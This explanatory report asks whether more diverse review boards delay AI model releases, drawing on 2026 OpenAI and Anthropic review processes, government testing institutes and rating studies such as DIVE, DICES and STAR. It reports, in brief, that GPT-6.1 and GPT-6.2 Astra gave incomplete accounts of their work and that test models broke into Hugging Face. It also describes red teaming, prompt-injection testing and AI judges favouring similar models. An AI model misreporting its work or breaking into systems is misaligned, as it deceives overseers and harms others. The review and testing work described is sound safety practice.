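Diversity speeds up these simulated groups when it makes each step more informative. A hasty agent's choice is useful if everyone knows how little evidence that agent needed, and a fact is more useful if nobody else had it. Delays appear when information reaches only a few people at a time, when members share facts from a large pool at random, or when social groups discount each other's evidence in a network that already shares little. These delays are worth accepting if the evidence is weak enough that the group might otherwise settle on the wrong answer, but they have no benefit if the evidence is clear.

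All of these models count steps or units of simulated time, and none allows for a step taking longer in a diverse group. Suppose a uniform team needs 30 turns to reach a decision and a diverse team needs 20. The diverse team would be faster in Kudesia's simulation. But if each turn takes two minutes in the uniform team and four in the diverse one, because members have to explain their terms, the diverse team would take 80 minutes and the uniform team 60.

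The models also leave out preparation, deadlines and the authority of a chair who can end a discussion. They show how diversity could delay or speed up a decision, but they are not measurements of review boards and can't predict how many hours or days a particular board will take.

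## Who reviews an AI model before release, and how long does it take?

The company that builds an AI model usually decides when to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic use internal reviewers, government institutes and private evaluators, but neither the American nor the British institute can block a launch. Most published figures on timing don't measure the reviewers' own work. Most delays in 2026 whose cause is public came from a fault in a model or its safeguards. A dispute among government officials probably contributed to one delay.

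### OpenAI's two review bodies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the main reviewer is a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group checks whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for its abilities. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

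The group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice, so the group can't stop a release even if all its members agree.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, explains that the committee can require new safeguards or halt a release. It quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Kolter added that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models "many other times".

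This testimony is direct evidence that a review board has delayed AI releases, but not that its members took a long time to agree. If a committee talks for ten minutes and asks for a test that takes ten days to run, the decision lag could be ten days even though the deliberation time was ten minutes. Not For Private Gain notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers, so outsiders can't tell how many of these delays led to a better decision.

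The committee's membership is only partly clear. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a Verge article from September 2024, lists four members: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. They were a computer scientist, a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer, so the committee had a fair amount of job-related diversity. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join Kolter on the committee, but it did not list the other members. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and also advises the US government's AI testing centre. In that job, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

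The Safety Advisory Group is harder to study. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the group's role but doesn't name its members. Leaders from different parts of a company probably know different things, but readers can't tell from that how many are biologists or security engineers, or how demographically diverse the group is. To test whether diversity slows the group down, a researcher would need to know who took part in each review and how long it lasted.

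Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may" also ask independent experts to assess risks, test safeguards or advise the Safety Advisory Group. Not For Private Gain considers this weaker than the Preparedness Framework's commitment to work with third parties. In December 2025, OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The council's role was to advise, so it would not add another vote on release.

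Too few staff could cause delays even if the reviewers agree. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors have dedicated staff to help oversee the company. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had split up the team that tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks and moved the work to other groups. A lack of dedicated staff or the team's breakup could create a backlog of models awaiting review, or lead to quicker and shallower reviews. Neither source reports a backlog.

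### Anthropic's power to hold a model back

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of Anthropic's main safety policy, thezvi argues that the policy contains no check that a model must pass before release. On this reading, Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise not to release potentially unsafe models and now commits to holding back only when it leads its competitors.

Anthropic has nevertheless held models back. According to passages from Amodei's essay that Johnson quotes, besides the pause in general releases that Amodei announced in November 2026, the company limited its own employees' use of one of its most advanced models while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. A company can evidently stop a release without a rule requiring it. But a voluntary stop is harder for outsiders to predict, or to attribute to a particular group of reviewers, than one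 that follows from a published threshold.

### Government institutes

The main American testing body is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies also give it versions with fewer safety restrictions, so testers can see what a model can do when it isn't refusing requests.

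The centre has little influence over releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to follow its advice. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November it had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without published assessments, outsiders can't check how accurate its reviews are, or whether a different mix of reviewers would make them more accurate.

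Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than the American centre. ABC News put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer, which also counted a temporary federal loan, reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, and companies give it access voluntarily.

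The British institute seems to find more vulnerabilities than the American centre, or at least to get more of its findings published. Transformer looked at the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The reports listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the quality of American testing, because the companies choose what to report and the centre's agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

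### Private evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and another without the usual restrictions, and let it read the model's raw reasoning, the text the model produces while working towards an answer (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public report, a step that could delay the report without delaying the model's release.

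Three other organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work by:

- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studied the model's biological knowledge, its ability to carry out biology tasks and its refusals
- Irregular, which tested its cyber abilities
- Gray Swan, which tested whether hidden instructions in outside material could take control of it

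These evaluators tested different things, so they could report separately without agreeing on a verdict. OpenAI's own reviewers then had to decide what the combined results meant for the launch. Any disagreement about whether a biological risk outweighed a commercial benefit would arise at that stage.

Companies also choose their outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. Anthropic has gone further than most companies by placing staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson reported. Evaluators who already have access can start testing sooner than those who must wait for a contract and an account.

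METR and SecureBio have each worked with both companies. If the same specialists test competing models, they may miss the same kinds of faults in each. Hiring an outside evaluator therefore makes one company's review more varied, but doesn't necessarily make errors less correlated across the industry.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations in his November essay, according to Scripps News. Both are proposals, and companies still decide most of the terms of outside review.

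### How long reviews take

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets no minimum or maximum time for reviewing a model before release. Dates and deadlines from 2026 give some idea of the timescales, but only the first period in this table limits the time reviewers have with an unreleased model.

| Period | Length | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| US government access to a model under the June executive order | Up to 30 days | Cybersecurity testing before other trusted partners get access |
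| OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra until its release | 27 days | Further testing and stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's announcement that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 days | Preparing a different version |
| Anthropic's wait before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones | 14 days | Limiting AI's role in building its successors |
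| Anthropic's postponement of its next training run | 6 weeks | Staffing and technical changes |

The executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to create a voluntary testing scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a developer could ask whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could give federal evaluators up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The order didn't require companies to wait the full 30 days or for approval.

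The effect on a launch depends on when access begins and how much of the 30-day window the government uses. Suppose a company gives federal evaluators access on 1 September and plans to bring in its other partners on the 15th. The partners start 16 days late if the government takes all 30 days and the company waits, but on time if the government finishes in two weeks.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the scheme. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official therefore did not confirm whether the final version kept the 30-day limit.

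GPT-6 Astra has the clearest public timeline. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing the model two days later.

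OpenAI had known for weeks that the model might be Critical, so those two days don't mean that it rushed the review. The full 27 days don't measure how long the review took either, because testing began before the first announcement and OpenAI was also building new protections during August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its stored versions and monitoring of everything it did inside the company.

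Part of the review also came well before the launch. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more employees could work with it. A model that failed those tests might reach customers later even if the final board meeting took an hour. The time between that meeting and the launch would not include most of the delay.

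OpenAI also had to decide how much protection was enough. Not For Private Gain criticises the company for rating Astra as Critical before updating the Preparedness Framework to set out safeguards for Critical models. Reviewers without a written standard may need longer because they have to agree on the standard as well as on whether the model meets it. Or they may finish sooner, if they accept whatever safeguards are ready in order to meet a launch date.

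OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got the model on 3 September and that other paying customers would get it later. If a review had delayed the second group by a week, the announced launch date would not have changed.

According to the same report, OpenAI paused some of its development work for two weeks that summer after models it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in the break-in. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. It is unclear whether the pause delayed Astra.

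### Why OpenAI and Anthropic held models back

The clearest example of a finding that delayed a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back on 28 September because of how the model behaved. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1, so the 50 days between those dates don't measure a delay in its release. Users eventually got a new Astra model instead, 36 days after GPT-6.1's planned release date if that was 12 October, or 49 days after if it was 29 September.

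It is also unclear how far the extra time fixed the original problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had also faulted the way GPT-6.1 reported its work. Because OpenAI compared the new models with the older GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. OpenAI may also have decided that other improvements made up for the weakness.

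Neither Beaumont nor CBS News identifies the body that decided to hold back GPT-6.1 or describes a split among reviewers. The Safety Advisory Group's discussion could have lasted anywhere from minutes to a week, but there is no sign that the model waited in a queue for review.

Anthropic's delays had two causes. One was that its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models, so it paused general releases. This was also a finding, but about the safeguards rather than the models. According to the passages Johnson quotes, the pause would last until the classifiers improved, so its length depended more on engineering work than on how long reviewers talked.

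The six-week postponement of training was planned, and Amodei said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted it. Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computers that would better protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft. Scripps News described these as staffing and technical changes. Having too few safety staff can create a backlog, so the extra staff may prevent later delays, but Anthropic did not describe the postponement as a response to one.

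Amodei also said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The six-week delay could then last until the company's leaders agree that enough has improved. Disagreement among them would matter more than it did when they chose the first date.

### When officials disagree

The US government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 comes closer to a delay caused by disagreement, although it was a withdrawal of a model already on the market rather than a late release. On the seventh day of the dispute, the weekly newsletter *AI 173* reported that Fable would refuse a direct request to hack a server but would repair security flaws in code that a user supplied. The user could then use the repair to work out how to attack the original code.

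The administration told Anthropic to fix this before it restored access. According to the newsletter, no such fix was possible, because a model that can repair security flaws must also be able to recognise them. If that is right, more testing would not have settled the matter, because the two sides agreed on what the model could do but not on whether that was acceptable.

Transformer describes the government's decision as the result of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while other officials pushed for different terms. The government's own testing centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little apparent influence. The administration also delayed and then approved GPT-5.6,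 and the centre again had only a minor role.

These officials had different priorities and allies, and perhaps different knowledge. But they were not a review board weighing the same technical evidence, and nobody compared them with a less diverse group. The episode shows that disagreement can keep a model from users, but it is not evidence that diverse reviewers take longer to agree.

### American tests before British ones

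In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

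The request was about the order of reviews and didn't depend on a fault in any particular model. The official called it the policy for "every new frontier model". The June executive order had a similar sequence, with federal evaluators getting access before other trusted partners, but the British institute may not count as a partner under it.

Reviewing in sequence could delay a launch or leave the second reviewer too little time. Suppose a model is ready for outside testing 40 days before its planned launch. If American testing takes 30 days and British testing then takes 20, the company must launch 10 days late, cut the British tests to 10 days or skip some of them. If both institutes start at the same time, both can finish before the launch.

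In September, the British institute seems to have missed the chance to review new models rather than delayed their launch. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, without giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro reported that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models, but did not report that any launch had waited for the institute.

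The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September. Either the practice was less uniform than the official's description suggests, or the Americans sometimes finished their review early enough for the British to test a model before its launch.

The White House reversed the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cited The Telegraph. Companies could then share models with the institute again. Access remained voluntary, so a company facing a launch date can still give the British testers fewer days than they want, or none.

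## Does a more diverse set of reviewers delay an AI release?

None of the studies described here compares both the errors and the speed of diverse and homogeneous AI release boards. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) call such boards understudied in *How to design an AI ethics board*, which offers arguments about design rather than measurements. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with people who rate AI output for safety, and from a few mixed panels that review research or technology. It suggests that diverse reviewers notice some harms that others miss, mostly bias and hate speech. It gives little sign that mixed membership alone delays a launch, though vetoes and extra rounds of review can.

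### What diverse raters notice

Safety raters judge whether a model's output is harmful. They aren't a review board, but a board may rely on their ratings.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The 637 raters came in similar numbers from 30 groups, each defined by gender, age range and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

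The groups differed only slightly on average. When raters judged harm to themselves, women gave higher scores than men with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding figure was 0.57 for Black and white raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. The gender and ethnic gaps narrowed when raters judged harm to others.

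Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small reviews by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Among the 450 images in the "bias" category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups of raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (5 to 6 per cent) that the other raters would probably have passed. White raters would probably have passed 17 that the others flagged. These figures would probably be lower for ordinary output, because the researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

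Those earlier raters, who were trained in a safety policy, missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters flagged, but fewer of the violent or sexually explicit ones. Two automated safety filters also missed many bias cases. But Rastogi and colleagues counted the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, which makes that group look more alert. They also had no demographic information about the policy-trained raters, so they can't tell whether the gap came from background or training.

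An earlier dataset suggests the opposite. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had a diverse group of 104 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the labels. The expert label was "unsafe" but the group's majority verdict was not in 30 per cent of the conversations, while the reverse was true in 4 per cent.

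Majority voting may explain part of this. If 40 of the 104 raters find a conversation unsafe, the majority label is still "safe", so recruiting people who notice a problem won't change the result if the other raters outvote them. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels may reflect what is unsafe under the company's policy, and ordinary users may disagree.

### Red teams and the groups they target

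Red teamers attack a model to find out how it fails. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues had 225 of them hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Some had instructions to try to get it to produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race, gender or both. Other participants then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rules.

Judges who belonged to the targeted group found a violation in 45 per cent of cases. For judges from outside the group, the figure is 30 per cent in the paper's text but 39 per cent in its table. The higher figure fits better with the table's separate results for hate speech and stereotypes, where outsiders found violations in 41 per cent of cases of each type. Members of the targeted group found violations in 50 per cent of the hate speech cases and 44 per cent of the stereotype cases, but only the hate speech difference was statistically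 significant. Most conversations were judged only by members of the group or only by outsiders, so differences between the conversations could account for some of the gap.

Attackers who belonged to the targeted group weren't significantly more successful. In this experiment, people's backgrounds had a clearer effect on how they recognised harm than on how well they provoked it. A company that can recruit only a few people might therefore gain more from varied judges than from varied attackers, at least when testing for hate speech.

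The judges' written reasons suggest that members of the targeted group and outsiders each missed some problems. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A panel drawn only from the targeted group could miss some of these failures to challenge prejudice.

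### Disagreement without a right answer

Diverse raters disagree a lot. In the DIVE data, their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging forecasts cancels opposite errors, which are measured against the outcome. Harm ratings have no such outcome, so if one person rates an image 1 for harm and another rates it 5, nothing shows that their average of 3 is closer to the truth than either rating.

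Some questions in a safety review have a right answer, even if it is hard to find. For example, a model's instructions for making a toxin either work or don't, so reviewers who disagree can look for evidence. But whether a joke demeans an ethnic group depends partly on how people take it, and further testing may not reduce the disagreement.

Reviewers can still be accurate about how many people would object. Suppose that 10 per cent of a product's users belong to a certain group, and that a reply would offend 60 per cent of that group and 10 per cent of everyone else, or 15 per cent of all users. A panel that mirrors the users would estimate about 15 per cent, while a panel with nobody from the group would estimate 10. With either estimate, the board would still have to decide whether to give extra weight to the view of most of the group. A wider range of raters may make that decision harder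 by making the board aware of the question.

Weidinger and colleagues found that raters also disagreed at times because they interpreted the instructions differently. For example, they disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rules. A company can settle such disputes by writing clearer rules. Aroyo and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from careless ratings and badly designed tasks. Until they can, a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence that a panel is catching more problems.

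### Panels of AI reviewers

AI reviewers are fast, and a company can run several different models at once. Each model adds more to the review if it makes different mistakes from the others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond chance.

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results would match on 82 per cent. If their results match on 91 per cent instead, they have gone half of the way from 82 to 100, which gives a similarity of 0.5:

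(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refined this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gave to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. In the correlation formula for forecasts, this means that ρ rose with accuracy, so each extra AI reviewer would add less.

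The researchers also tested AI judges, which marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71 per cent of the time, and those of a model from Meta's Llama family 67 per cent of the time. But the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41. An AI panel might therefore be lenient towards a new model that resembles its members, whichever company built them.

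These results come from multiple-choice tests of old models, and newer models may differ from one another more or less than those did. In a 2026 forecasting experiment, Aitchison and colleagues found that Grok still added something the other leading models didn't. A developer could check how much its own AI reviewers differ by measuring how often they miss the same known faults.

Telling one model to imitate different people is a weaker substitute. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Google model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would. The correlation between its ratings and the group's real ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, so it still predicted them poorly. A larger model might do better.

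### How long the extra ratings take

Human raters don't need much time either, because they can work in parallel. Raters in the DIVE study took 37 minutes on average to rate their images. In the DICES study, the median time for one conversation was two minutes, so one rater would need roughly 12 hours for all 350 conversations.

Recruiting diverse reviewers may take longer than the rating itself. Weidinger and colleagues' STAR team could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted. If a company requires every attack to be judged by someone from the group it targets, the review can't finish until the group with the fewest reviewers has judged all the attacks aimed at it. Even so, the STAR team collected all of its conversations and judgements within January 2024.

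Resolving disagreements takes further time, but only for some cases. In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and then rated the conversation. With more diverse raters, more conversations would probably need a third rating.

### A mixed panel at Stanford

Boards whose members must agree could lose more time. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines research proposals before an AI institute at the university releases their funding. Its panel has included professors of anthropology, computer science, history, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. In its meetings, the panel discusses only the proposals that worry its members most.

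Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals.

| | Large grants | Smaller grants |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 6 | 35 |
| Sent back for a reply | 6 | 10 |
| Sent back more than once | not reported | 3 |
| Supported in the end | 6 | 35 |

In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, the panel raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned. It let 18 of those 26 go ahead without asking for a reply. Raising a new issue therefore didn't usually add another round of review.

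Bernstein and colleagues don't report how many days the process took. The funding programme had to allow extra time for it in its schedule, so even a proposal that passed at once may have been funded later than it would have been without a review. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that if staff screened the proposals first, the professors would have about half as many to read.

Some of the panel's work came from its mix of disciplines. Members disagreed about how readily to criticise a proposal or recommend rejecting it, and about whether a flaw in a study's method is an ethical problem. Sociologists may say that it is, because bad research can mislead public policy. A panel of computer scientists might never have had that discussion. Once a panel has agreed on an answer, though, it can reuse it for later proposals.

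The burden on researchers seems to have been modest. They wrote a statement of about a page, and one engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of ways to misuse their technology. Another engineer complained that the last round of replies felt like busy work. Nearly all interviewees said they would not have time for a more demanding process. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, although Bernstein recalls in Stanford University's *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

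In the same survey, 58 per cent said the process had influenced the design of their project. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects responded, and those who disliked the review may have been less likely to. In interviews about 15 projects, four people could name a specific change they had made. One had reorganised the whole project around privacy.

This is fairly good evidence that the review was useful, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers' diversity was, because there was no panel of similar people for comparison. Two computer scientists might also have raised new issues in most of the proposals, simply because they came from outside the project.

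### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, is larger and has more power. According to Schuett and colleagues, it had 22 part-time members in 2023, and its bylaws required them to come from different parts of the world. It decides by a majority of the members present, so one member can't block a decision. Members can't abstain from deciding a case.

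Some of the board's rules could cause delay regardless of who its members are. Its bylaws require at least eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person but normally only two days for a remote one. If an AI company copied those rules and insisted on meeting in person, a review could wait two months for its first meeting. A board with members on several continents might have more reason to meet remotely, and could then start sooner than a local board that always met in person.

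Another reason the Oversight Board is a poor guide to release delay is that it reviews content decisions Meta has already made. A long deliberation keeps a user waiting but doesn't delay a product release.

### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta also reviews new features before launch, and in 2025 it planned to make these reviews much faster. Human evaluators had done almost all of the work. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), internal documents showed that the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. heise online's *Internal documents* adds that these assessments covered AI safety, misinformation and the protection of minors.

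According to TipRanks's summary of the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks the AI had identified and what the team had to do before launch. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for complex ones, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks using AI*. Products in the European Union would continue to go through a separate process.

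Current and former employees told NPR that they feared letting AI make difficult judgements about real-world harm. Moneyoval's account of the plan includes a former executive's warning that putting speed ahead of scrutiny could leave risks to society unaddressed.

If the product team doesn't realise that a feature could hurt a particular group, its questionnaire answers may leave out the facts an AI reviewer would need to notice the problem. A human reviewer with different experience might think to ask about them. Using one AI system to review most products could also repeat the same mistake across them, while separate human teams would probably make different mistakes.

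Meta's plan shows that the company thought human review took too long, but not that diversity was the reason. Replacing people with software removes queues, meetings and limited working hours as well as differences of opinion, so it would have made reviews faster even if all the reviewers had been alike.

### Do broader boards cause delay without better decisions?

People who prefer small boards of specialists can argue that every new perspective brings more objections, and perhaps a veto, without improving the final decision. Some of the evidence supports them. Stanford's panel sent 16 proposals back but eventually supported them all, though at least one member had wanted to veto several. Recruiting attackers from the targeted groups did not make STAR's red team significantly more successful. Bergold's research on juries found that diverse groups had better discussions but did not reach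 more accurate verdicts.

But a panel can approve every proposal and still change some of them. Stanford's panel asked researchers to improve their projects, and some did. An AI review board that approves every model could likewise be useful if developers strengthen their safeguards to get approval, and counting rejections would miss that effect.

The opposite argument is that a narrow board saves a few days now but loses more later, when the company has to repair a harm the board missed. Schuett and colleagues expect diverse boards to be more likely to identify risks that nobody has seen before. The DIVE and STAR results partly support this for risks involving bias and hate speech. They don't show that demographic diversity helps find cybersecurity flaws or dangerous biological abilities, for which differences in expertise are more likely to matter.

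There is less evidence about how much delay late repairs cause. One researcher at Stanford said the panel's advice could have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data it concerned. An AI company could face the same problem on a larger scale if a reviewer objected to a model's training data a week before launch. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 shows that a model can be taken off the market because of a problem found after launch, though nobody has shown that a more diverse board would have prevented the withdrawal.

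Whether a broader board saves time depends on how often it finds important faults. Suppose it adds three days to every review and, in one model out of 20, catches a fault that a narrow board would have missed. The 20 reviews take 60 extra days in total, so the broader board saves time only if repairing the fault after launch would have taken more than 60 days longer than repairing it before. A company may still accept a net delay for safety if the fault would have hurt people.

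### Vetoes, size and independence

The effect of diversity depends on the board's voting rule. Suppose each of five reviewers would object to 10 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. If they all think alike, they object to the same models, and the board does no better than one reviewer. If their errors are unrelated, the result depends on how many objections it takes to stop a release.

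| Board of five | Safe models held back | Dangerous models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Identical reviewers, any rule | 10% | 60% |
| Unrelated errors, majority vote | 1% | 68% |
| Unrelated errors, one objection is enough | 41% | 99% |

With a majority vote, diversity helps this board catch more dangerous models and hold back fewer safe ones. If every member has a veto, the diverse board catches almost every dangerous model but holds back four times as many safe ones as a board of identical reviewers would. A company with such a board might blame diversity for the delays, although a different voting rule would remove most of them. Real reviewers' judgments are neither identical nor completely unrelated, so the actual differences would be smaller.

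Larger boards make the problem worse. With ten such reviewers, each holding a veto, the board would hold back 65 per cent of safe models. Schuett and colleagues report that most AI ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members. They argue that larger boards can be more diverse and handle more cases, but that members of smaller boards can discuss a case and agree more easily. They also suggest that committees can decide faster because they involve fewer people. A company could therefore keep a broad board and give each decision to a few of its members, though each committee would have a narrower range of knowledge.

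Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to adopt decisions if it requires too large a majority or too many members present. Such a deadlock delays a release only if the company needs the board's approval to launch. If the company can launch unless the board objects, it can still release the model on time, even if the model is unsafe.

Reviewers' independence from the company is separate from their diversity. Employees from different departments may know very different things but all depend on the company for their salaries, while a group of outside lawyers may be independent but miss the same technical faults. Schuett and colleagues expect outside boards to be less influenced by a company's incentives but slower to get the information they need. Adding outsiders could therefore make a board both more diverse and slower because they have to wait for the company's documents,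 even if they agree with everyone else as soon as they have read them.

Outside members may also have little effect if the company can ignore them. Axon, which makes police equipment, had an 11-person ethics board. In 2022 Axon announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools, and nine members resigned. The board hadn't delayed the announcement, because the company hadn't consulted it.

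## When does the delay disappear?

A long review delays a launch only if the launch has to wait for it. A company can often avoid the wait by having its reviewers work at the same time, start earlier or use criteria they have already agreed on. It can also end the review before everyone has finished, but then it may lose the knowledge it appointed a diverse board to provide.

### Five reviewers and one launch date

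In this example, five reviewers each examine a model and write a report. A report takes 4 days on average, but the times follow an exponential distribution, so most take less than 4 days and a few take much longer. The reviewers' times are independent. The company's own safety testing takes 14 days, and it can launch the model once both the testing and the review are complete.

If the reviewers work one after another, the review takes 5 × 4 = 20 days on average. If they all start on the same day, it ends when the slowest one finishes. With five people at work, the first report arrives after 4/5 of a day on average. Four people are then still working, so the next report takes another 4/4 of a day, and so on until only one person is left:

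4/5 + 4/4 + 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1 = 9.1 days

If any three reports are enough, only the first three terms count, and the average is 3.1 days.

Each report has about a 3 per cent chance (e^(−14/4)) of taking longer than the 14 days of testing. The chance that all five are ready in time is 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent, so a parallel review delays the launch about 14 per cent of the time.

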